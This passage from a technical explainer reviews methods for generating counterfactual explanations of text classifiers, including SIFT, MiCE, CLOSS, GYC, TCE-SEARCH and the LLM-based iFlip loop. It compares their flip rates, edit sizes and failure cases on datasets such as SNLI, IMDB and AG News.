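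The explanation is plausible for SST-2, but the PubMed figures don't fit it well. The averaging network's rewrites contain nearly twice as many nouns on SST-2 but 9% fewer on PubMed. The convolutional network's rewrites lose punctuation on one dataset and gain a lot of it on the other. The only large shift that appears on both datasets is the increase in placeholders in the recurrent network's rewrites.

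The decoder may also cause some of the repetition. For the averaging network it repeated "boring", but also "terrain", "screenplay" and "ticket", which indicate little about whether a film is good. Running SIFT on an averaging network with random weights would help settle this, because any repetition that remained could not come from what the classifier had learned.

Pfeiffer and colleagues also looked up the adjectives in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that scores words for positive and negative sentiment. The positive score rose by 23.6 percentage points for the averaging network, 9.7 for the recurrent one and 4.3 for the convolutional one. The negative score rose by 16.1, 6.9 and 5.5 points. By this measure, the rewrites do intensify sentiment, but "funny" gets the same score even when "not" comes before it.

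They also compared the rewrites with extractive rationales, which are short subsets of words that suffice for a prediction. The overlap was 81.5% for the averaging network and about 70% for the other two. This suggests that SIFT mostly selects words for the averaging network and rephrases more for the others.

All three classifiers are small and predate transformers, the type of network that BERT and later language models use. A transformer relates each word to all the others, so an explanation based on averaging or keeping the strongest response doesn't directly apply to it.

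### What the rewrites change when the label is swapped

Pfeiffer and colleagues produced counterfactuals by giving all sentences of one class the label of another and training the decoder on them. The classifier was frozen, so the decoder could reduce the loss only by writing sentences that the classifier would give the new label. The researchers then trained the decoder again in the opposite direction. Covering every possible change among the five PubMed labels would take 20 such runs.

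If this were the only aim, the decoder could write the same enthusiastic sentence for every negative review. That would flip every label and reveal nothing about the individual reviews. The loss therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the original, based on cosine distance. In its usual form, this is

1 − cos(x̄, x̄′)

where x̄ is the average of the word vectors in the original and x̄′ the average in the rewrite. The distance is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

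This keeps a rewrite roughly on its subject. But an average doesn't depend on word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are at distance 0, and the penalty doesn't stop the decoder from scrambling a sentence. The penalty also doesn't count changed words. Replacing "bad" with "good" may increase it very little, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors.

The next table gives the flip rate towards the target label, the top three words by PMI, and the top three in SIFT's rewrites. The SST-2 and PubMed figures are for the recurrent network. For natural language inference, Pfeiffer and colleagues used SNLI and an early neural classifier from 2015.

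| Target label | Flip rate | Top words by PMI | Top words in the rewrites | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive | 98% | best, love, fun | but, come, it | 0.49 |
| SST-2, negative | 98% | too, bad, n't | nothing, awkward, lacking | 0.54 |
| PubMed, objective | 98% | compare, investigate, evaluate | to, whether, clarify | 0.40 |
| PubMed, conclusions | 99% | should, suggest, findings | larger, confirm, concluded | 0.00 |
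| SNLI, contradiction | 70% | nobody, cats, sleeping | sitting, cave, women | 0.37 |
| SNLI, neutral | 30% | winning, vacation, favorite | one, out, batman | −0.01 |

A flip rate of 98% is high, but it includes any sentences that the classifier had already mistakenly given the target label. Placing the rewrites in the four-case table also requires their true labels, and Pfeiffer and colleagues did not have people label them or judge their grammar. The dictionary scores did move toward the target label. For the recurrent network, the positive score rose by 20.2 points when the target was positive, and the negative score rose by 31.5 points when it was negative. This suggests that many flips agree with the task, but it doesn't show how many do.

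In two examples for the recurrent network, SIFT changed "now it's a bad, embarrassing movie" to "now it's a good, unexpected movie", and "fails to bring as much to the table" to "manages to bring as much to the table". A human reader would change the label in both cases, so if the classifier did too, its behavior matches the task here. The second example is more useful because it changes only one word.

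For the averaging network, SIFT turned "invincible is a wonderful movie" into "invincible is a wonderful movie however", which is still a positive review. If the classifier now outputs "negative", it relies on "however", which is an artifact; otherwise, the edit failed. Pfeiffer and colleagues don't report the prediction for this sentence or a flip rate for the averaging network, so we can't tell which happened. But "however" also appears at the end of another rewrite that was meant to be negative, so it is worth testing. Appending it to a few hundred positive reviews would take minutes.

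### The premises with "sleeping" and "cat"

On SNLI, SIFT rewrote only the premise, and the decoder received no information about the hypothesis. This probably explains much of the weak result for neutral, where the flip rate of 30% is below the one third that a randomly drawn label would reach. To turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, the decoder has to remove a conflict with a sentence it has no access to.

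Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that going from entailment to contradiction is easier because a new premise that contradicts the old one will most likely also contradict whatever followed from it. This is often true, but not always. As captions for the same photograph, "Two cats are running through a field" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field", yet both entail that there are animals outdoors.

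One original premise was "adults with their kids are riding on a small red train", with the hypothesis "there are people on the train". SIFT rewrote the premise as "adults with people are riding small are train on on sleeping on on", and the classifier labelled the new pair a contradiction. As far as the new premise can be interpreted, there are still people on the train, so this flip belongs in the artifact cell. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude from such examples that the classifier relies too heavily on artifacts such as "sleeping" and "cats", which Gururangan and colleagues had found by counting words.

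One problem with this conclusion is that Gururangan and colleagues found those words in the hypotheses, while SIFT rewrites the premises. SNLI pairs each premise with hypotheses for all three labels, so a word in a premise appears with each label about equally often, and the training data contain no direct link between "sleeping" in a premise and contradiction. The classifier may have learned the link from hypotheses and applied it to premises, or it may have compared the two sentences, as it is supposed to. In another example, SIFT replaced a dog running through water with a cat, and the hypothesis was about two dogs, so the word "cat" is a sound reason for the label. Pairing the rewritten premise with a hypothesis about a cat in water would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the classifier still found a contradiction, it would probably be reacting to the word itself. The new premises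 are also garbled, so the flips may not carry over to ordinary captions.

### Comparing the rewrites with word counts

The last column of the table is a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same words. To calculate the unweighted version, take the number of word pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite order, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose one list ranks three words A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three pairs agree, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The weighted version gives more weight to words near the top. If the pair of A and B counts double, the result is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. A value of 1 means the lists are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

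Pfeiffer and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that the classifier has memorised artifacts of the dataset. For SST-2, where the correlations are highest, this doesn't follow, because words such as "awkward" and "lacking" are good reasons for a negative label.

For SNLI, they report that many of the top terms overlap, but the two top-five lists for contradiction share no words. "Sleeping" and "cat" are on the PMI list and in some of the rewritten premises, while SIFT's top five are "sitting", "cave", "women", "hand" and "one".

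A low correlation is also ambiguous. The correlation for PubMed conclusions is almost exactly 0, although "confirm" and "concluded" are sensible words for a conclusion. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the decoder picked up such words during its training on unlabelled text. The two lists also measure different things, since SIFT's list contains the most frequent words, which favours "but", "it", "to" and "on". Calculating the PMI between each word and whether a sentence is an original or a rewrite would give a fairer comparison, because words equally common in both would drop out.

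### What later methods kept

Later researchers mostly stopped training a rewriter for each classifier. Gilo and Markovitch object that a generator trained on a fixed loss may need extensive retraining whenever the requirements for its texts change. With SIFT, even a new target label requires another training run. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020) avoids this retraining by steering an existing language model, GPT-2, towards the desired label without changing its weights. Its evaluation also includes human judgments of whether the generated texts are plausible and grammatical, which SIFT's lacked.

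The method in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) is closer to SIFT. It still uses the classifier's gradients to find new wording, but it adjusts the word vectors of one text at a time, and a language model proposes words from the result. The loss penalises changes to each word's vector separately, which favours leaving most words unchanged. Pope and Fern use classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, and they evaluate the results with a fluency score and human judges.

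The editor that Ross and colleagues built uses the classifier's gradients only to choose which words to mask, and T5, a pretrained language model, fills the gaps, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). One version of *iFlip* (2026) uses neither the classifier's gradients nor its weights. It puts the classifier's label and percentage confidence in a written prompt that asks a language model for a revision.

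The Gumbel-Softmax itself is still used to choose among a limited number of options. *Explaining Recommendation System Using Counterfactual Textual Explanations* (2023) uses it to choose replacement words that push an item out of a recommender's top results. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses it with a classifier's gradients to change categories in tables, which don't have to be grammatical.

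## Searching for the smallest edit that flips one text

SIFT writes only one new version of each sentence, even if the classifier's label stays the same. A search generates many edited versions of one text, runs the classifier on each, and uses the results to choose the next edits. Ross and colleagues' search method, MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), produced the edit from "7/10" to "4/10". MiCE trains an editor once for each classifier and then runs a separate search for each text.

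### How MiCE trains its editor

The editor is T5, a pretrained language model that can fill gaps in a text. Without further training, T5 fills a gap with words that suit their surroundings, and in a negative review the surroundings mostly call for something negative. The first stage therefore trains it to take account of a label:

1. For each text in the classifier's training data, MiCE computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each word's vector. It adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components to get one number per word.
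2. It masks the words with the highest numbers. The share of words it masks varies at random between 20% and 55%.
3. It puts the label in front of the masked text and trains T5 to restore the missing words.

The label at this stage is always the text's own, so T5 is never trained to change a label. It learns only which words go with which label in the places that matter most to the classifier. Neighbouring masked words form a single gap, so a replacement can be longer or shorter than the original.

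Ross and colleagues tried training the editor with the true labels and with the classifier's predicted labels. The choice made little difference, except on the reading-comprehension dataset RACE, where true labels raised the flip rate from 91.5% to 94.5%. Someone without the true labels can therefore still train an editor.

### How MiCE searches

To make a negative review positive, MiCE computes the gradients again, masks the words with the highest gradients, and puts the label "positive" in front of the text. The editor fills the gaps in 15 ways, and the classifier labels each version.

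If MiCE masks too few words, the editor may be unable to change the label, but masking too many makes the edit larger than it needs to be. MiCE looks for a share in between with a binary search, which halves the range at every step. Ross and colleagues don't spell out how the search moves through the range, but *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) does so for RELITC, a successor that uses the same kind of search. RELITC tries a smaller share if at least one edited version got the target label, and a larger share if none did.

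On a 230-word review, a four-step search between 0 and 55% could start by masking 63 words, or 27.5% of the review. One version flips the label, so the search next masks 32 words. No version flips it this time, so the search goes up to 47 words, where one does, and finally tries 40.

This procedure can miss small edits in two ways. The fillings are random samples, so if none of the 15 tried at 32 words flips the label, the search moves on to masking more words, even if a sixteenth filling would have flipped it. Also, the smallest share that four halvings can reach is 3.4%, or about 8 words in this review, so MiCE can change a single word there only if the editor happens to restore the other masked words.

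If no version gets the target label in the first round, MiCE keeps the three versions with the highest probability for that label and edits each of them further. This beam search runs for at most three rounds. Ross and colleagues write that it stops as soon as one edit produces the target label. Taken literally, that would leave no use for the smaller shares, so the rule presumably applies at the end of a round. When MiCE finds several successful edits, Ross and colleagues report the smallest.

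When a classifier has more than two labels, they target the label with the second-highest predicted probability. This is probably the easiest label to reach, so other targets might have lower flip rates.

The search takes a lot of computation. The first round starts from one text, so four steps with 15 fillings each give 60 candidates. Each later round starts from three texts and gives 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidates. A search that uses all three rounds therefore produces 420 candidates, each of which the editor has to write and the classifier has to label. Ross and colleagues limited their IMDB test to 5,000 reviews because of the computation required. At about 15 seconds per review, that many take about 21 hours on one machine.

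### What makes the edits small

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on IMDB reviews, on newsgroup posts with six topic labels, and on RACE, where the editor could change only the passage and not the question or the answers. All three classifiers were built on RoBERTa-large. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate towards the target label, the share of words changed, and a fluency score, which compares how well a language model predicts the edited text and the original. A score of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

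| Version of MiCE | IMDB | Newsgroups | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, predicted labels | 100% / 17% / 0.98 | 99% / 26% / 0.97 | 92% / 33% / 0.98 |
| Random masking | 100% / 26% / 0.96 | 97% / 38% / 0.93 | 80% / 44% / 0.95 |
| T5 without the first stage | 99.5% / 36% / 0.96 | 94% / 42% / 0.94 | not tested |

On IMDB, the weakened versions flip almost as many labels as the full method, because even an untrained editor eventually produces a successful edit. It gets dozens or hundreds of attempts per review. Training the editor mainly makes its edits smaller.

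Most of that gain comes from the label in front of the text. On IMDB, Ross and colleagues also trained an editor without labels and searched without them. Its edits changed 37% of the words, compared with 36% for T5 with no extra training, so practice at filling gaps in film reviews apparently helped little by itself. The figure was 36% with the label only during the search, 33% with it only during training, and 17% with it in both stages.

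When an edit changes a third of a RACE passage, the flip still has many possible causes. The fluency scores also call for some caution. The scoring model is another copy of T5, so it may well assign high probability to text that T5 generated, and an average can hide strange results. In a newsgroup post about baseball stadiums, for example, MiCE turned "the New York Football Giants" into "the New York Football Atheists", and the label changed from "rec" to "alt". This edit is informative because the only "alt" newsgroup in the dataset is about atheism. But nobody would write that post, so we learn little from it about how the classifier labels ordinary ones.

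### Comparison with human edits

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with the expert edits in the IMDB contrast set, using the 76 reviews for which the expert's edit also flipped their classifier's label. MiCE flipped the label on all 76. It changed 17.9% of the words on average, compared with 14.9% for the experts. The fluency scores were 0.95 for MiCE and 1.01 for the experts.

The edits were similar in size but often in different places. MiCE changed 29.8% of the original words that the experts changed. Picking 18% of the text's words at random would include about 18% of those words, so the overlap is only somewhat above chance.

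MiCE is supposed to show what the classifier's label depends on, while the experts were changing the true label, so a low overlap between their edits is not a fault. To make the wording of "A dull film 3/10" positive, a person replaces "dull", but the smallest edit that flips the invented rating classifier replaces "3/10". The overlap is zero, and the edit to the rating is still the correct explanation. An editor that always matched people would be useless for studying a classifier, because it would produce the same edits for every classifier.

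A low overlap doesn't show that an explanation is good either, since a search that settled on irrelevant words would also have a low overlap. Ross and colleagues chose the 76 reviews because the classifier responded to the experts' changes. Each of these reviews has at least two different edits that flip its label. Each edit shows one way to change the prediction, but not everything the prediction depends on.

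### Undoing one change at a time

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits aren't strictly minimal, despite the method's name. An edit is strictly minimal if no smaller part of it would produce the target label by itself. MiCE masks many words at once and, if the new text flips the label, keeps everything the editor wrote. In a review of a film about the murderer Ed Gein, it changed "bored silly" to "laughed silly", which plausibly helps make the review positive. It also changed "What ruins this" to "Another annoyance", a milder complaint that may not have helped flip the label.

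A simple check is to undo each change in turn and run the classifier again. Suppose an editor turned "A dull film 3/10" into "A fine film 8/10", which the invented classifier scores at +3. If we restore "dull", the score falls to +1 and the label stays positive, so changing the rating alone was enough to flip it. If we restore "3/10" instead, the score falls to −1 and the label goes back to negative.

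With more changes, the order of work matters. An edit may contain two changes that are each sufficient. Undoing either one then leaves the label positive, and someone who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. A better procedure is the following:

1. Undo one change and run the classifier.
2. If the text still gets the target label, leave the change undone. Otherwise, put it back.
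3. Go on to the next change, and repeat the whole pass until no further change can go.

Treating neighbouring changes as one unit helps, because restoring a single word in the middle of a rewritten phrase often produces nonsense. Each test runs the classifier once and doesn't use the editor. An edit of 40 words would need 40 classifier runs for the first pass, fewer than the 60 candidates in MiCE's first round.

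The resulting edit can still contain unnecessary changes. Suppose it inserts the phrase "not bad" into a review that is already positive without it. Removing only "not" leaves "bad", which may turn the review negative, and removing only "bad" may do the same, so both words stay even though neither is needed. Ruling this out requires testing every smaller combination of the changes. This is feasible for ten changes, which have 1,022 such combinations, but not for 40, which have about a trillion.

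Recording the probability of the target label at each step also helps to show how much each change moved it. A search that stops at the first flip often stops just past the threshold, where undoing almost any change will reverse the label, even though that change may have moved the probability by only a percentage point.

### CLOSS: optimising the word vectors first

Pope and Fern gave their method of 2021 the name CLOSS, for Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-guided Search. Where MiCE masks important words and leaves the wording to an editor, CLOSS first asks what the classifier would need at each position. It represents the text by its word vectors e₁ to eₙ and looks for changed vectors e′ that minimise

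L(e′, y′) + Σⱼ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

Here L is the classifier's loss for the target label y′, which is low when that label is probable. The second term adds up how far the vectors have moved. A vector moves only if doing so lowers the loss by more than it increases the second term, so most vectors stay close to where they were.

The new vectors rarely belong to real words. CLOSS therefore passes them through the classifier's network to a final layer that predicts words. This layer comes from the language model the classifier was built on, and Pope and Fern retrain it briefly because training the classifier has changed the network below it. CLOSS predicts words this way after each of 30 optimisation steps and takes one new word per position each time, which gives 30 possible replacements for every word.

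CLOSS must next choose among the replacements, some of which work only together. In one review, BERT's label changed from negative to positive when "dying to see the result" became "loving to see the result" and "does not have highs and lows" became "does not lack highs and lows". Ranking replacements by their separate effects could miss such pairs, so CLOSS ranks them by a form of Shapley value, the average that SHAP uses for highlighting.

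Suppose we have three possible replacements, A, B and C, and always apply two at once. A and B together raise the probability of the target label by 0.6, A and C by 0.5, and B and C by 0.1. The pairs with A average 0.55 and the pair without A gives 0.1, so A's value is the difference, 0.45. The same calculation gives −0.15 for B and −0.3 for C, so the search would start with A.

Real texts have too many combinations to try, so CLOSS keeps only the positions with the largest gradients and samples about 300 combinations, however long the text is. A beam search then adds replacements one by one, starting with those with the highest values, and stops as soon as the label flips.

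Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on IMDB reviews of up to 100 words and on QNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. CLOSS could change at most 15% of a text. It failed to flip the label for 3.5% to 5.1% of texts, depending on the classifier and dataset, and its successful edits changed only about 3% of the words. The gap between this and MiCE's 17% suggests that many of MiCE's changes are unnecessary, although the 17% comes from longer reviews and a different classifier, and also counts insertions and deletions, which CLOSS can't make.

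Removing either the Shapley values or the optimised vectors made the method less reliable. For BERT on IMDB, the failure rate rose from 4.1% to 11.6% without Shapley values, and the edits became almost twice as large. Without the optimised vectors, the failure rate rose to 8.4%, but the texts became slightly more natural. Optimisation finds vectors that strongly affect the classifier, including some that no normal sentence would produce.

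Some edits produce strings that aren't words. BERT and RoBERTa split rare words into pieces, and CLOSS can replace one piece at a time. It turned "I loved this mini series" into "I lovedoo mini series", which removes the praise without deleting anything. In another review, it flipped BERT's label by changing "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie", although "fantastic" still appeared twice. Such edits expose a weakness, but ordinary reviews would hardly ever trigger it.

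The edits on QNLI are easier to use. Changing "When was Luther's last sermon?" to "When was Luther's new sermon?" flipped the classifier's label for a sentence about "his last sermon" from answer to non-answer. CLOSS also flipped a label from non-answer to answer by replacing "commentators" in a question with "agreements", a word close to "agreement" in the accompanying sentence. Pope and Fern conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on words that the question and the sentence share.

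Increasing the number of possible replacements per position from 30 to 300 reduced the search's failure rate for RoBERTa on IMDB from 4.2% to 0.4%. Most of the earlier failures had occurred because the right word was not among the candidates. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's label is stable.

### GYC: steering a text generator

MiCE and CLOSS replace parts of a text and keep the rest. GYC, the method in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, instead uses GPT-2 to regenerate the whole sentence. While GPT-2 generates text, it stores numbers for every word so far, and each new word depends on them. GYC steers the model by adjusting these numbers.

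It first adjusts them, working from left to right, until GPT-2 reproduces the original sentence. It then adjusts them further to raise the classifier's score for the target label. An added term rewards variety, so that one sentence yields several counterfactuals. For "I am very disappointed with the service", the results include "I am very pleased to get a good service".

If the classifier provides no gradients, GYC can use REINFORCE, which generates several sentences, scores each one, and makes the words of high-scoring sentences more likely. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, but it learns from a single score per sentence, while a gradient shows how to adjust each word.

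GYC changed the label for 70% of its sentences on Yelp reviews, 72% on encyclopedia entries and 43% on news. XLNet, a separately trained classifier, assigned these labels, and any label other than the original counted as a flip. The figures therefore don't measure how often GYC flipped the classifier that steered it. One baseline reached 75% on the encyclopedia entries by continuing from the first two words of each entry with text that had little to do with the rest of the entry. The topic examples are also unconvincing. When the target was "sci-fi", "The country is at war with terrorism" became "The country is at war with piracy at international waters".

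### Search with outputs only

Gilo and Markovitch avoid retraining by treating the problem as a general search through texts. Their method, TCE-SEARCH, can replace, insert or delete a word at each step. It takes new words from a language model trained on texts of the target class, from lists of words that are unusually common in that class and, for sentiment, from a dictionary of antonyms. It uses a second language model to discard versions that are much less plausible than the original.

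The search always continues from the version with the lowest value of

(1 − w) · g + w · h

where g is the distance from the original text and h measures how far the probability of the target label is from the required threshold τ: h = (τ − p)/τ, or 0 once p exceeds τ. Suppose τ is 0.5. Version A has changed 10% of the words and reached p = 0.3, so g = 0.1 and h = 0.4. Version B has changed 50% and reached p = 0.45, so g = 0.5 and h = 0.1. When w is 1, only h counts, and the search continues from B. When w is 0.5, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.30, so it continues from A.

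TCE-SEARCH starts with w = 1 to find a flip quickly, then halves w after each search to look for smaller edits. A user can stop it at any time and take the best edit so far. It always has something to return because it begins with the most similar training text that has the target label. If the search finds nothing better, it returns that training text, which is an entirely different text rather than an edit of the original.

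The method needs only the probabilities that the classifier outputs, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. RELITC can also work without gradients, by using SHAP to choose which words to replace. It fills the gaps in a different order from MiCE, starting with the one its language model predicts with the most certainty, so that the difficult gaps come last and have more context. Betti and colleagues report that RELITC is faster than MiCE and needs fewer changes.

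### How the methods compare

| Method | Access to the classifier | Cost per text | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE (2021) | Gradients | Up to 420 candidates, about 15 seconds on average for a review | Unnecessary changes |
| CLOSS (2021) | All weights; only for classifiers built on a language model | About 420 to 560 runs of the classifier | Non-words |
| GYC (2020) | Gradients, or outputs with REINFORCE | A new optimisation for each text, costly for long sentences | Label unchanged, or content lost |
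| TCE-SEARCH (2024) | Outputs | 2,000 language-model calls in the main tests | Large edits to long texts |

MiCE, CLOSS and GYC are older methods that use language models tiny by 2026 standards, but they still do fairly well in two comparisons from 2024. Gilo and Markovitch ran TCE-SEARCH and MiCE on the same RoBERTa classifier with four sentiment datasets. MiCE changed 27% of the words in Yelp reviews, while TCE-SEARCH changed 56%. On Amazon reviews, MiCE changed 32% and TCE-SEARCH 45%. TCE-SEARCH made smaller edits than MiCE on single sentences about films (21% against 26%), and the two were about equal on tweets. A search that changes one word at a time probably runs out of search budget on longer texts.

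TCE-SEARCH did better than MiCE on all four datasets when the researchers measured distance by meaning or syntax. But unlike MiCE, it optimised those distances directly, and it had a larger budget. Gilo and Markovitch estimate that MiCE needs about 1,080 calls per text. The same calculation with the smaller first round gives a maximum of 840.

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested CLOSS against other methods on a BERT classifier, with 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and QNLI. They used the version of CLOSS without optimised vectors and let it change up to 30% of a text. It flipped 96% of the labels on SST-2 and 99% on QNLI. GPT-4-Turbo, given only an instruction to write a counterfactual, flipped 88% and 42%. Its texts were more natural, as measured by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is for a language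 model (here GPT-2). Its median perplexity was 277 against 489 for CLOSS on SST-2, and 69 against 102 on QNLI.

McAleese and Keane attribute the gap on QNLI to the classifier's gradients, which CLOSS uses to choose positions and which the prompted model doesn't have. Feedback from the classifier may matter as much. CLOSS tests hundreds of combinations on the classifier before it returns one, while the prompted model wrote its counterfactual without being told whether an attempt had worked. Giving a language model the classifier's prediction after each attempt, as one version of the 2026 method *iFlip* does, would help separate the two explanations.

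## Having a language model write the counterfactual

A large language model is the easiest editor to set up because it needs only a text, a target label and an instruction in plain English, which is all McAleese and Keane gave GPT-4-Turbo. In some studies, the language model edits texts for a separate classifier, while in others it is also the classifier and writes counterfactuals to its own predictions. The edited texts often flip the label in both set-ups, but the edits may reflect what the language model associates with a label more than what the classifier relies on.

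### From a single prompt to a loop

The simplest method is to prompt a language model once to edit a text slightly so that its label changes. The basic version of FIZLE (Bhattacharjee et al., 2024) does this without telling the model which words matter to the classifier.

Classifier-Guided Generation (CGG) ranks the words of a text by gradient attribution and lists the top 25% in the prompt, along with a worked example (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025, *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*). FitCF, another method from 2025, also uses attributions to guide the edits.

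With a single prompt, the language model writes one text and stops, even if the classifier's label stays the same. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, turn this into a loop, which they call iFlip:

1. The editor receives the text, the classifier's label for it and a target label, and writes a first draft.
2. The classifier labels the draft. If it outputs the target label, the loop ends and returns the draft.
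3. Otherwise, the editor receives the original, the failed draft and some feedback, and writes a new draft. The loop returns to step 2, for up to five rounds of revision.

Wang and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback. Confidence feedback gives the classifier's label for the draft and the probability of that label. Attribution feedback lists the words that contributed most to the label, according to SHAP, LIME or one of two other methods. For written feedback, the editor criticises its own draft and then revises it accordingly. The critique prompt printed in the paper includes the classifier's label for the original but not for the draft, so the classifier adds little beyond indicating that another round is needed.

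According to the printed prompts for the other two kinds, the editor's draft already has the desired label and the editor should make the edit smaller. In a loop that stops at the first success, a draft sent back for revision would never have that label, so Wang and colleagues presumably used different wording for failed drafts.

### Flip rates and similarity

The main test used BERT-based classifiers for IMDB film reviews, SNLI sentence pairs, and AG News articles, which are labeled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For SNLI, the editor rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis. The table shows results for the largest editor, LLaMA3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each cell gives the flip rate and then the similarity between numerical encodings of the original and edited texts, where identical texts have a similarity of 1.

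| Method | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% / 0.868 | 41.6% / 0.707 | 40.2% / 0.903 | 53.4% / 0.929 |
| CGG | 88.7% / 0.869 | 52.6% / 0.694 | 30.7% / 0.846 | 27.1% / 0.937 |
| iFlip, written feedback | 99.6% / 0.895 | 90.0% / 0.527 | 56.6% / 0.821 | 68.0% / 0.861 |

On IMDB, the revision loop can't explain the improvement over FIZLE, because the editor needed only 0.01 rounds of revision per review on average. Nearly every first draft already worked. The wording of the first prompt, which includes a hint about the task, is a more likely reason.

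On AG News, the editor needed 0.8 rounds on average. The flip rate was more than twice FIZLE's, but similarity was a quarter lower. One article reported that the mining company Gold Fields had won an appeal in its fight against a hostile takeover, and the target label was "World". One draft replaced the takeover with "international concerns" and mentioned the United Nations, but the classifier still output "Business". The next draft also dropped the rival company and added a discussion "on the world stage", and the label changed. That draft kept little of the article apart from the company's name and the word "appeal", so many different changes could have caused the flip.

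Wang and colleagues describe the loss of similarity as moderate, at 4.95% on average for a 78.8% higher flip rate. But results varied widely between datasets. With LLaMA3.3-70B, iFlip's edits to film reviews were closer to the originals than FIZLE's, while iFlip's edits to news articles were often close to rewrites.

On SNLI, the loop stops only when BERT predicts the target label, but the flip rate counts any changed label. In one pair, the premise described a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis was "The girl is outside." BERT labeled the pair neutral, although most readers would call it entailment. The target was contradiction, so the editor moved the girl indoors. BERT still predicted neutral for two such drafts, then entailment for a third, which counts as a flip.

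The editor had done what a person would do, and its failures are more informative than many successes would be. The first two of those drafts changed the true label but not the predicted label, so they show that the classifier missed a change of meaning. FIZLE's failures can be useful in the same way. It turned an article about IBM's record-breaking supercomputer into one headed "IBM Claims Tennis Crown", and the classifier still output "Sci/Tech". Wang and colleagues rightly present this as an unnatural edit, but it also suggests that the name "IBM" may be enough to keep the label in place. Replacing the name would test that.

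### How much the feedback matters

iFlip differs from a single prompt in two ways: the editor gets more attempts, and it gets feedback between them. Nguyen and colleagues tested extra attempts without feedback. Their editor wrote 5 versions of each IMDB review and 10 of each SNLI pair. The classifier labeled all of them, and the researchers kept the closest version that flipped the label.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as editor and a BERT classifier, this check raised the flip rate on SNLI from 45% to 84%. It also reduced the average edit from 5.3 to 3.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), because there were now several successful versions to choose from. On IMDB, the flip rate rose from 93% to 99%.

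Naming the important words helped much less. It reduced the SNLI flip rate for all three editors that Nguyen and colleagues tried, with Llama's rate falling from 45% to 40%. The editors changed 70% to 75% of the listed words, compared with at most 40% when they weren't given the list. But in one film review, GPT-4o-mini swapped listed words for near-synonyms, replacing "look" with "glance" and "matches" with "fits".

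Extra attempts help with some texts more than others. If each of ten versions had an independent 45% chance of success, 99.7% of the SNLI pairs would flip. Only 84% did, so some pairs must be much harder than others for this editor.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of feedback more directly, using a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B. The table gives flip rates on the BERT classifiers. In the first row of results, the editor tried again after a failed draft without any feedback. In the second, it received randomly chosen words, presented as important, as feedback.

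| Feedback | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Words ranked by SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

With the same editor, FIZLE flipped only 31% of the AG News labels. Retrying without feedback flipped 74%, and no kind of feedback in the table added more than 6 points. Feedback made the largest difference on SNLI premises, but random words did slightly better there than any real signal. Perhaps any new material in the prompt makes the editor less likely to repeat its failed draft.

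Wang and colleagues found the written critique to be the most consistent single kind of feedback overall, but it also takes the most time. On AG News, OLMo2-7B took 17.9 hours with the critique and had a lower flip rate than with confidence feedback, which took 7.3 hours.

### Stopping at the first success

Wang and colleagues also let OLMo2-7B run through all its rounds, even after a draft had reached the target label, and scored the final draft. With confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 96.4% to 67.7% on IMDB, from 78.4% to 50.7% on AG News, and from 66.0% to 34.0% on SNLI premises. With written feedback on IMDB, the flip rate barely changed.

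In one SNLI example, the editor reached the target label and then lost it in the next round. The premise was about a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the hypothesis was "A man making designs in the dirt outside." BERT labeled the pair neutral, and the target was contradiction. In round 1, the editor only changed "outside" to "outdoors". In round 2, it wrote "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", and the label changed to contradiction. In round 3, it added that a man in a robe was also making designs outside, and the label went back to neutral. The hypothesis grew longer in the last two rounds, but the label stayed neutral.

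The experiment is a good argument against using the last draft, but it doesn't show that the loop should stop at the first success. One could save every successful draft, continue for a few rounds, and choose the one closest to the original, as Nguyen and colleagues do with their candidates. That might have produced a smaller edit in the carpet example. The successful draft there shares little with the original except the man, so it barely helps explain why the original was labeled neutral.

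In another example, the printed premise and hypothesis are the same in all five rounds, yet the label alternates between neutral and contradiction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to instability near the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels. But a fixed classifier gives identical inputs identical labels, however close they are to the boundary. Either the printed texts leave out a difference, or something other than the text varied between runs. Running the classifier twice on the unchanged original would reveal that kind of variation before anyone interprets the label changes.

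### The editor's own idea of the label

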